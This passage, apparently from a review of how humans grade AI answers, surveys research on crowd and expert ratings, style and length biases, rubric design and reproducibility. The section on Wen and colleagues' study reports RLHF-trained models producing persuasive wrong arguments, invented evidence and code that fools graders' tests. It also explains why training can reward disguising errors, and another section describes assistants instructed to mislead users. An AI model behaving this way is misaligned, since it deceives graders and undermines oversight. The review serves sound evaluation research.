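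These "experts" had a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not training in the subjects of the questions, and Wu and Aji had removed questions that needed special knowledge. Almost anyone knows that ten cups of coffee are a bad remedy for stress, so missing expertise can't explain why the crowd penalized such errors only mildly. The crowd graders may have cared more about style or read carelessly.

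A second round of grading, in which Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, suggests that careless reading is the likelier explanation. On accuracy alone, the crowd still rated the short correct answer (963) about level with the short answer full of major errors (955), while the experts put them 253 points apart. If the crowd had noticed the errors but cared more about style, they would have rated the correct answer clearly higher on accuracy.

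### Confident wording

Tone can also change how many errors graders notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and with uncertainty. The models summarised news articles, described products and wrote how-to guides. Crowdworkers then marked which kinds of error each answer contained, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 to estimate the true error rates.

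The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in the assertive answers. The cautious tone led them to think the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, perhaps because these answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

The instructions changed the content as well as the tone, so this result depends on error counts made by the researchers, who knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

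An overall impression can also affect graders' answers to narrow questions. In another test, Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge an answer's facts regardless of the question, and sometimes showed them an answer that belonged to a different question. The workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them. A separate accuracy score may therefore not be an independent judgment of accuracy.

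When other crowdworkers gave each answer a single quality score, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did. Quality scores also correlated with how assertive the answers seemed, at 0.68. The correlation alone can't show whether assertiveness raised the scores or better answers sounded more assertive.

### Length and formatting in large collections of ratings

Larger and newer collections of ratings show similar patterns, though no experimenter controlled the answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 chatbot answers in late 2023. They scored several answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. Of 12 features of the text, length had the strongest association with the scores. Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average, after the researchers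 accounted for the other features and for which model wrote the answer.

Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual. This association was weak (0.09 standard deviations), but there was almost none for answers dense with numbers and names (0.01). Some participants may have used length as a sign of accuracy, as in the earlier model. Taste also mattered, since people who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight.

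*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, or 11% higher after the researchers accounted for length and language. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. A more varied vocabulary went with 17% higher odds after the same adjustments.

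A small advantage like this can still change a ranking if some models use a lot of formatting in every answer. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, one version of Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th out of 116 models.

The effect of length varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes preference data in which the answers people chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected 940. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two outputs was almost always the one the researchers had designed to be better. Annotators chose that one only 67% of the time, so they can't simply have been picking the longer output.

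### Approval before and after training

Developers often use human ratings to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then adjust the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Any weakness in the ratings can pass through the reward model into the answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people with relevant skills but little time could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students who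 knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it.

For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and another that imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

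| Task | Wrong answers approved, before training | After | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, the models got hardly any more answers right, but graders approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. When the models were trained with the task-specific reward, graders were less accurate than random guessing.

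The graders put in at least as much effort on the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). But the wrong answers were harder to recognise. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a grader wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the grader's tests.

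Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with how the researchers had trained the reading model. The code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general reward and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human graders.

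Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. Their objections concern how the misleading answers came about, not whether people believed them. The original study is therefore still good evidence that persuasive wrong answers can fool capable people in a hurry, but weak evidence that ordinary training produces such answers.

### Why training widens a blind spot

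Graders can become less accurate even if nothing about them changes. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and graders catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. They catch 60 of the 100. If training removes errors in proportion to how often graders catch them, 5 obvious errors and 35 subtle ones remain. The same graders now catch only 15 of the 40, or 38%. The model has still improved, because the number of errors that graders miss has fallen from 40 to 25.

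The outcome is worse if the model learns to disguise its errors. A model that can't find the right answer may get a better score by inventing a plausible quotation. If 45 of the 50 obvious errors become subtle instead of disappearing, graders miss 67 of the 100 errors.

Wen and colleagues seem to have observed this second process. They calculated how often graders approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the disappearance of easy errors can't explain the increase.

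The earlier model shows why training might favour disguising errors over improving accuracy. If correctness should count for half the score (w = 0.5) but graders can see only a tenth of it (s = 0.1), a one-point gain in correctness raises the score by 0.05 points, while a one-point gain in fluency raises it by 0.95. Training will therefore improve fluency first unless correctness is far easier to improve. If graders can see all of it (s = 1), the two gains raise the score equally. The corrected experiment fits this account, because giving the reward model the passage allowed it to score correctness, and the trained model became more accurate.

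Hosking and colleagues found some early evidence of the same effect on tone. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. But the models differed in other ways too, so RLHF may not be the cause.

### An assistant that is always wrong

Graders can become more sceptical when they learn which of their verdicts were wrong, but many never find out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this feedback matters, using GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which are far more capable than the models in the 2023 and 2024 experiments.

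Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. It was right about all of the first four questions in some groups and wrong about all four in others. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often it changed the participant's mind.

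| Experiment | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1: participants learned the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| 2: participants did not learn them | 90% | 89% |
| 3: participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| 3: participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one that the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and without feedback the assistant still talked nearly half of them out of it after being wrong four times in a row. (The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.)

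In the second experiment, participants without feedback said that the always-wrong assistant made mistakes more often than the always-right one, but they followed its advice just as much.

Being right made the assistant more persuasive only when participants had some confidence in their own answers. In an analysis of all four experiments combined, people who were 50% confident in their answer were about equally easy to persuade of a true answer and a false one. Among people who were 90% confident, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. The earlier model predicts this if confidence partly reflects knowledge, because people who know little about a question have little to check the argument against.

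Much of the persuasion also came from the explanation. In the third experiment, participants changed their minds 42% of the time after a conversation but only 17% of the time when the assistant just stated an answer. Jones and colleagues also found that assistants that opened with flattery succeeded more often. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. If it did, that would be worrying for grading, because lay raters often fail to notice when a chatbot takes the user's side.

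These participants were making decisions rather than grading answers, and most were psychology students. The assistant was also instructed to mislead them, which developers don't normally do. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often models mislead people, but they suggest that practice alone won't teach graders to spot persuasive errors if nobody tells them the right answers.

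### How far style is part of quality

Some of these preferences may reflect good judgment. A patient can't use advice she can't understand, headings help people find what they need, and a longer answer may cover something a shorter one leaves out. If these preferences do reflect good judgment, a ranking that removes the influence of style loses useful information.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing the French rankings with benchmarks. If formatting only distracted voters, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to models' results on tests with known answers. Instead, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability, fell from 0.72 to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and to 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation on the other six benchmarks, although each of these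 differences was small enough to be due to chance.

This gives the reply some support, at least for comparisons between whole models. Better models may also format their answers more, which would make style a rough sign of ability. But style becomes a less useful sign as developers learn what voters like, because a weak model can use bold text as easily as a strong one.

Readers may also rely less on formatting once they have spent more time with a model. In votes after a single exchange, more bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning, compared with 7% in votes after a longer conversation. The association between varied vocabulary and winning barely changed. However, people who choose to continue a conversation may differ from those who vote straight away.

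The reply doesn't work when the question is about accuracy. Hosking and colleagues asked their crowdworkers specifically about errors, and someone who reports fewer factual errors because an answer sounds confident has made a mistake. Good style can even make a wrong answer more dangerous, because the patient on warfarin is more likely to take a double dose if the instructions are easy to follow.

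## Experiments that change the instructions

An experimenter can also keep the answers and the graders the same and change only the task. There are four main choices:

- the unit of text, such as the whole answer or one sentence at a time
- the number of criteria, such as one overall score or separate scores for accuracy and clarity
- the number of points on each scale
- whether graders score each answer alone or choose the better of two

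Many studies change several of these four choices at once. Replacing "rate this answer from 1 to 5" with a list of yes-or-no questions adds criteria and removes scale points, and either one could explain a change in agreement. A researcher can make all four choices without giving the graders any knowledge of the subject, such as facts about warfarin.

### Grading one sentence at a time

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the unit of text being graded matters, using medical answers. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app and collected three answers to each, from physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six other physicians, with 3 to 15 years of clinical experience, graded the 300 answers, and each answer was graded by three of them. They judged whether each answer was correct, was relevant to the question and communicated the risks.

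Each physician graded answers in two ways, in alternating blocks. In one, they scored the answer as a whole. In the other, they scored up to six randomly chosen sentences, one at a time, with each highlighted in the full answer. Both versions came with a detailed codebook of definitions and examples, so the experiment doesn't compare a vague guideline with a precise one. The table shows agreement between the physicians, measured by Randolph's kappa.

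| Quality | Whole answer | One sentence at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

The last column has two figures because the researchers calculated agreement both on individual sentences and on a single verdict per answer, which was "incorrect" if any sentence was. Scoring sentences separately can raise the agreement figure even when physicians don't agree more on what matters. Two physicians who disagree about one sentence in six still agree on 83% of the sentences, even if that sentence is the only one that matters. Agreement on correctness was about as high for the single verdicts, so this effect can't explain the rise.

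Randolph's kappa assumes that graders who guess would use every label equally often. With three labels, a kappa of 0.74 means two physicians gave the same score about 83% of the time, and 0.90 means about 93%. Like AC1, it stays high when nearly everything gets the same label, and these physicians found very few incorrect sentences. The study is therefore good evidence that physicians can agree when a sentence is correct, but weak evidence that they would agree about errors.

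Grading by sentence probably helped with correctness because physicians no longer had to decide how much each sentence should count. Suppose an answer contains five sound sentences about warfarin and one that recommends a double dose. One physician might call the answer mostly correct, and another might call it incorrect because the advice is dangerous, but both would call that one sentence wrong. The researchers now decide once how much a bad sentence matters, when they set the rule for combining the sentence grades.

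Relevance is different because it depends on the rest of the answer. A sentence about how warfarin slows clotting could be useful background to the advice or a distraction from it, and two physicians scoring it separately can reasonably disagree. The usual fault with risks is a missing warning, which leaves graders no sentence to mark. Agreement on risks was low either way, and Bologna and colleagues suggest that a checklist of the risks an answer should mention might work better.

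The unit of text also changed which answers came out best on correctness:

| Author of the answer | Whole answer | One sentence at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders mistook length for substance when they scored whole answers. If so, the graders had a bias usually associated with crowdworkers, despite their medical training and a codebook. But they may have had a good reason to prefer longer answers, because a short answer can leave out something important without containing a false sentence, and grading by sentence would miss the omission.

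Grading by sentence took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for whole answers. The researchers found that grading only three sentences took about as long as grading the whole answer, and that the scores had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the scores from all six sentences. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the three sentences are part of the six. It would be about 0.71 even if the scores of the sentences in an answer were unrelated. Three sentences may be enough to compare the average quality of two models, but not to find dangerous answers, because if one sentence in six recommends the double dose, a random sample of three misses it half the time.

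All the graders were physicians, so the study shows how a narrower question helps people who already know the answer. Five non-experts who graded the warfarin answer sentence by sentence would probably all accept the incorrect instruction "take two tablets today". They would spend twice as long grading, and their agreement would be perfect even though the grade was wrong.

Non-experts may gain more when the evidence is in front of them. Bologna and colleagues were following up *LongEval*, a 2023 set of guidelines by Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues for evaluating long summaries. *LongEval* found that grading smaller units raised agreement on faithfulness, which means that the source supports everything in the summary. A careful reader can check a sentence of a summary against the source without expertise, at least if the source is written for general readers, but nothing in the warfarin answer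 lets a reader check the dose.

### Adding up separate criteria

Scores on individual criteria can be unreliable even when their total is fairly reliable. In a paper on automated essay scoring (AES), *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) analysed 631 written answers by German university students, which trained raters had scored against lists of criteria. For one task, 122 students gave arguments for and against using personalised nudges to save energy, and two or three raters scored each answer.

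| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha | All raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the problem | 0.65 | 95% |
| Gives arguments on both sides | 0.40 | 62% |
| Number of arguments (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 17% |
| Coherence (0 to 3) | 0.30 | 17% |
| Contains coherent economic reasoning | 0.17 | 47% |
| Reaches a clear conclusion | 0.04 | 29% |
| Total score | 0.65 | not reported |

The total is the average of a rater's scores on the six criteria. Averaging criteria cancels errors as averaging graders does, so we can use the Spearman–Brown formula with criteria in place of graders. The six alphas average 0.31, so the total would have a reliability of about 0.73 if all six criteria measured one underlying quality and had independent errors. Its actual reliability, 0.65, is a little lower, as we would expect if the criteria measure partly different things or if a strict rater is strict on all of them.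 Raters gave the lowest score on every criterion to students who hadn't seriously attempted the task, and these easy cases probably raised agreement on the total.

Baumartz and colleagues conclude that the raters disagreed on individual criteria but agreed more on a holistic assessment. However, no rater gave one. If the raters had given each answer a single score for overall impression, that score might have been as noisy as their scores on any one criterion.

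This result is compatible with the physicians' higher agreement on single sentences. Narrowing a question can make each judgment more reliable, and adding up many judgments can make the total more reliable than any one of them. A teacher can rank students by a total of noisy scores, but needs a reliable score for the specific criterion to tell a student that the conclusion was unclear.

A total can also hide a serious fault. An answer about warfarin that meets five of six criteria still scores 83%, even if the one it fails is about the double dose. *DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) used a rule that prevents this. Three experts scored 360 simplified German sentences from 0 to 100 for simplicity, fluency and how well they preserved the original meaning. If a sentence scored below 25 on any of these criteria, its lowest score became its total. Otherwise the total was a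 weighted average.

Alpha was 0.75 for this total, 0.78 for meaning, 0.38 for fluency and 0.37 for simplicity. The total was no more reliable than the meaning scores alone and correlated with them at 0.88, so most of its reliability probably came from that one criterion rather than from averaging.

In an earlier English study, whose method Korobeynikova and colleagues adapted, graders rated all three qualities on one scale, and alpha was only 0.32. The comparison is loose because the languages, texts and graders differed. But the joint scale has an obvious weakness, because the three qualities don't always rise and fall together. In the German data, simplicity and meaning had a correlation of only 0.25. Graders using a joint scale have no clear way to score a sentence that is very simple because it has lost half its meaning.

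Breaking a task into yes-or-no questions does not guarantee agreement either. The student raters had discussed and practised using the criteria, but their alpha on the yes-or-no item "Reaches a clear conclusion" was still close to zero, apparently because one rater had a different idea of what counts as a conclusion. For the medical tasks in the same study, raters mostly checked whether a student had mentioned a particular diagnosis, symptom or treatment. Alpha reached about 0.67, often treated as the minimum for tentative conclusions, on 32 of the 72 medical scores but only 5 of the 31 economics scores. Naming the thing to look for probably helped, although expertise may have contributed too, since doctoral students graded the medical answers and student assistants graded the economics ones.

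### Points on the scale

Two graders can notice the same fault and still label it differently. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) saw this in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* because they asked crowdworkers to explain their scores. Eight workers, chosen for the quality of their reasoning, judged whether AI answers to questions about news articles were complete. Five of them graded each answer as complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing all the information. In one case, several workers pointed out the same omission, a passage about Sherpas who might not return, but some called it minor and others major.

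A rule about what counts as major can fix this kind of disagreement, even if researchers apply it after the grading. Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each label and explanation into a score out of 100, using a rubric that deducted 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for a major one. The new scores were closer to those of experts who had applied the same rubric to the same explanations. But agreement between workers stayed about the same, so they disagreed about more than the labels. Even when the researchers merged the four labels into "complete" and "incomplete", kappa was only 0.33.

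Using fewer points has a similar limitation. Bologna and colleagues had their physicians use a 5-point scale but merged it into three points for the analysis, because the difference between "agree" and "partially agree" added variation without adding useful information. Merging labels cannot lower percent agreement, since two graders who chose the same label will still match afterwards. A rise in agreement may therefore not reflect any real improvement in grading. Merging also does harm if it removes the distinction between an answer with a minor slip and one with a dangerous error. Weighted kappa avoids this problem because it keeps the original labels.

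Neither study gave different scales to comparable groups of graders, so we can't conclude from them how many points a scale should have. The results do suggest that the labels matter more than the number of points. For example, a 5-point scale that defines "major" as "could change what the patient does" may work better than a 3-point scale that leaves "major" undefined.

### Choosing between two answers

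In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets Combining Crowdworkers and Comparative Judgement*, Henkel and Hills (2023) compared absolute and pairwise grading in two experiments. In the first, about 40 crowdworkers read short Wikipedia passages and judged answers to questions about them. One group decided whether each answer was correct, and the other chose the more correct of two answers. In the second, about 250 crowdworkers listened to recordings of students reading stories aloud and judged how natural and expressive the reading sounded, either by sorting each recording into one of two categories or by choosing the better of two recordings.

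| Task | Measure | One at a time | In pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about a passage | Accuracy | 73% | 86% |
| Answers about a passage | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Reading aloud | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The improvement in the first experiment may have come mostly from giving workers two chances to recognise an answer, rather than from comparison being easier. Every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, so a worker who recognised either could work out the other. Suppose that workers know whether an answer is correct 46% of the time and otherwise guess. They will be right about 73% of single answers. If knowing one answer in a pair is independent of knowing the other, they will know at least one 71% of the time and be right about 85% of the pairs. This rough estimate is close to the observed 86%, and it assumes no improvement in the workers' judgment.

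Someone who compares two real AI outputs usually has no guarantee that exactly one is correct. Researchers can add a "both are wrong" option, but choosing it requires the same absolute judgment that the pairwise format was meant to avoid.

The second experiment had no right answers, so the higher alpha cannot come from listeners knowing that one recording was wrong. It may still depend on how the researchers paired the recordings. Listeners will agree much more if one student reads fluently and the other stumbles over every word than if both read fairly well.

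Pairwise grading can also help when graders have no standard in mind, as it did for the crowdworkers who saw human and GPT-2 stories side by side. But graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. The workers who judged single answers had an alpha of 0.66, which means that two of them gave the same verdict about 83% of the time if they used "correct" and "incorrect" about equally often. Their verdicts were right only 73% of the time, so some of the wrong answers must have misled most of the workers, even with the passage in front of them.

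### Brief training

Instructions can also direct graders' attention, but this only helps if they can recognise what they are looking for. In Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, crowdworkers tried to tell texts by GPT-3, a 2020 model, from texts by people. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes, and each worker judged five. Some workers had no training, while others went through one of three short introductions:

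- instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style
- three practice texts, with the correct answer and an explanation after each guess
- three practice pairs, each with one human text and one by GPT-3, also with explanations

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written instructions | 52% |
| Practice texts | 55% |
| Practice pairs | 53% |

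Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference overall, and their effect was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Alpha, which measures agreement between workers, was never above 0.11. The experiment did not test pairwise grading, because workers saw pairs only during training and then judged single texts like everyone else.

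The practice texts did change what workers paid attention to. Clark and colleagues classified a sample of the reasons workers gave for their verdicts. Without training, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content. After the practice texts, 33% concerned form and 50% concerned content. In the earlier model's terms, the training shifted weight from visible qualities to hidden ones but didn't make the hidden ones much easier to see. For example, telling workers to look for factual errors in a local news story helps little if they know nothing about the place.

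There may also have been few differences for graders to find. GPT-3 can produce accurate, well-written text, and a Reddit user can write an incoherent story, so a grader who can't tell machine text from human text might still be good at rating quality. No experts took part, so we can't tell whether expertise would have helped. The training was also very short, so the result doesn't rule out gains from hours of practice with feedback.

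### Who writes the criteria

A list of criteria can be worse than it looks if its author doesn't know what matters. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of AI answers to requests in areas such as coding, science and general conversation. They favoured difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. Experienced annotators then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers.

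In a smaller test, two people with experience of evaluating language models used these criteria to choose the better answer in 100 of the pairs. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 61% when they used criteria written by Google's Gemini model. Guessing would give 50%. Because the same people used both sets of criteria, the difference comes from the criteria and not from the graders' ability. The gap was similar when Gemini did the grading.

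The study didn't test people choosing without criteria, so it doesn't show whether Gemini's list helped them a little or misled them. The pairs were also unusually hard, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary answers.

In two of the examples, a grader who followed the model-written criteria would choose the worse answer. One user asked for code that would translate every possible query from one database language into another, which is not realistic. The human-written criteria required the answer to say so, while the model's criteria required it to use a particular software library. Another user asked how much 120,000 would earn in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written criteria rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, and the model's criteria rewarded correct arithmetic using an invented rate.

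Neither example requires much specialist knowledge, but criteria for specialist answers do. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared criteria by ten experts, ten lay users and five language models. The experts were dietitians and mathematics teachers, and the lay users had received help from a dietitian, nutritionist or tutor. Everyone wrote criteria for three requests in their field, first after reading the request and again after reading three AI answers to it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same for both fields. These are some of the criteria for nutrition advice:

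| Author | Choosing a breakfast cereal | Losing weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | Recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | Don't include specific diets such as keto or intermittent fasting |
| Lay user | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Give examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar |
| Model | Assess the added sugar and its possible impact in detail | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |

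The model's criterion about diets is sensible, but graders can apply it only if they know which diets are harmful. Anyone can apply the dietitian's version, because it names those diets. The lay users' criteria are also easy to apply, but an answer could meet them and still give bad advice. On average, each dietitian wrote 1.2 criteria about diet safety before seeing any answers and 2.0 afterwards. The lay users wrote none, and the models wrote 1.2 before and 0.2 afterwards.

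Experts' criteria can still conflict with what other people want. A model added a criterion that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar. A dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term. The dietitian may have been right that it would confuse most people, but lay users are well placed to comment on that because it is partly a judgment about readers. Lay users were also the only group that often asked for clear visual formatting in nutrition answers before seeing examples. A rubric could therefore take safety criteria from dietitians and presentation criteria from their clients.

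Reading the answers before writing criteria helps experts notice problems they had not anticipated. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an answer recommended them. But Szymanski and colleagues found that all three groups also began to write criteria about features the answers already had, such as bullet points or an encouraging tone. Such criteria can reward whatever the first few answers happened to contain. If experts wrote one list before reading the answers and marked any criteria they added afterwards, researchers could check whether the additions favour particular models.

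Szymanski and colleagues did not have anyone grade answers with these criteria, so we don't know how much better the experts' lists would work. They also gave the models only minimal instructions, and newer models might write better criteria.

HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark for medical answers, uses criteria written by physicians. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), classifies it as "atomic", meaning that each criterion is a single statement that is either true or false of an answer. This format suits passing expert knowledge to other graders, because a physician can put one fact into each statement. But an atomic criterion can still require expertise to apply. "Gives safe advice about the missed dose" and "tells the patient not to take a double dose" are both yes-or-no criteria, but only the second would help a grader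 who knows nothing about warfarin.

### Knowledge that the instructions have to supply

Most of the gains in these experiments came from making the task clearer. Physicians agreed more about correctness when they no longer had to decide how much weight to give a single sentence. A shared definition of a major omission would help workers who noticed the same omission agree on whether it was major. Non-experts can benefit from such changes as much as experts when they can observe the quality they are grading, such as when they compare a summary with its source or judge how naturally a child reads aloud.

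Clearer tasks don't solve the main problem with hidden errors, which is that graders lack the knowledge to spot them. Someone who doesn't know the rule about missed doses will approve the warfarin answer whether the scale has 3 points or 5, and whether they grade the whole answer or each sentence.

An experiment could separate the effect of a clearer task from the effect of added knowledge by giving experts and non-experts the same specialist answers and varying the instructions within each group. Some graders would get a one-sentence guideline, some fixed weights, and some criteria that name the relevant facts. Under the earlier model, fixed weights should mainly help the experts agree, while the named facts should mainly change the non-experts' scores. None of the experiments above had this design. Most tested only one kind of grader, and *RubricBench* used experienced evaluators rather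 than crowdworkers.

Even when an expert writes the criteria, a non-expert may not know enough to apply them correctly. If a criterion requires the answer to name a sign of serious bleeding, a non-expert may not realise that black stools count. The criterion's author can list acceptable answers, but only the ones they think of in advance. Suppose another reply correctly tells the patient not to double her dose, names the signs of bleeding and refers her to her clinic, but also suggests ibuprofen for her headache. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. A cardiologist would probably notice the mistake, but a non-expert who follows the three criteria exactly would give the reply full marks.

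## How grading is done in research and in companies

Readers can judge a set of scores only if they know what the graders were asked, and most published evaluations have left this out. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 578 papers from the main specialist meetings on generated text between 2000 and 2019. Of these, 165 included a human evaluation, and together they graded 478 qualities. For 311 of those qualities (65%), the paper didn't give the question that graders answered.

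The earlier figures on undefined criteria and the 15 meanings of "fluency" come from this audit. The 165 papers used 204 names for the qualities they graded. Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by what they seemed to measure and counted only 71 distinct qualities. Some papers used different names for the same quality, and some names had several meanings, such as "readability" with ten and "coherence" with eight.

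In 50 cases, one question covered two or more qualities, such as how grammatical and readable a text was, so each grader had to decide how to weight them.

The counts of 71 and 15 are approximate. When nine of the researchers independently classified the qualities in a test set of ten papers, their agreement was low (alpha = 0.12). They improved their guidelines before the final count, but still needed 25 to 30 minutes per paper. They attributed the low agreement partly to unclear descriptions of what was measured. If specialists with the full paper can't tell what "fluency" meant, the scores are hard to compare with those from other papers.

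### What recent papers report

Papers still often leave out details of how their human evaluations were done. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from the 2024 and 2025 computational linguistics conferences that used people to evaluate longer generated texts, and checked each for 20 details that someone would need to understand or repeat the evaluation. The median paper gave seven of them.

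| Detail | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Qualities graded | 98% |
| Number of texts graded | 85% |
| Number of graders | 77% |
| Guidelines for graders | about 50% |
| Agreement between graders | 46% |
| Graders' pay | 29% |

These figures are generous, because a paper got credit for saying anything about a detail. But a missing detail doesn't mean the researchers skipped the step. Some researchers who left their guidelines out of their papers probably had good ones.

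The papers most often used three graders. In the earlier example, the average of three graders' scores had a reliability of just 0.43. Only 22% of the papers described any steps to ensure grading quality, such as training or a pilot study.

About 71% of the papers gave some information about their graders. Of those papers, half used "domain experts", 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors. Mei and colleagues accepted each paper's description of its experts, so some of them may not have had training in the subject of the text. Authors who grade their own system's output know the subject, but they have a stake in the result.

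### What happens when researchers repeat an evaluation

Agreement between graders in one study doesn't guarantee that a second study would reach the same conclusion. The ReproHum project tests this by repeating published human evaluations. It began with 116 papers from 2018 to 2022, according to *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023). The researchers left out evaluations that would cost more than about $2,000, ran over a long period or needed highly specialised graders such as doctors. Only about 5% of the papers had enough public information to repeat the experiment. The researchers then wrote to the papers' authors up to three times, which raised the share to just under 20%.

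A second, random sample of 20 papers, which described 26 experiments, also gave 5%. The number of graders was clear in 14 of the experiments, the definitions shown to graders were clear in five, and one experiment made clear whether its graders had any training.

Some experiments weren't worth repeating even when full information was available. Belz and colleagues found reporting mistakes, errors in the scripts that ran the experiments, and researchers who had intervened by hand during an experiment.

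They also collected the results of repeats that other projects had run. Five of these show how the original graders and the new ones each ranked the systems. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

| What graders did | Correlation between the old and new rankings |
|---|---|
| Rated simplicity | 0.73 |
| Rated two aspects of information, meaning and grammar | 0.20 to 0.50 |
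| Rated grammar and preservation of meaning | −1 for both |
| Marked major and minor problems with comprehension and accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |
| Gave a preference | −1 for native speakers, 1 for other fluent speakers |

The ranking stayed the same on three of the 13 measures, and no repeat reproduced the original ranking on everything it measured.

The values of −1 look worse than they are. We would expect them if a study compared only two systems and these swapped places, which can easily happen by chance when the systems are close. Some repeats also changed the method. The repeat with −1 for both grammar and meaning used five graders instead of three and a 10-point scale instead of a 5-point one. The preference study had 25 graders the first time and 11 the second. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of using new graders, but they suggest that many published rankings of similar systems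 depend on details that researchers treated as unimportant.

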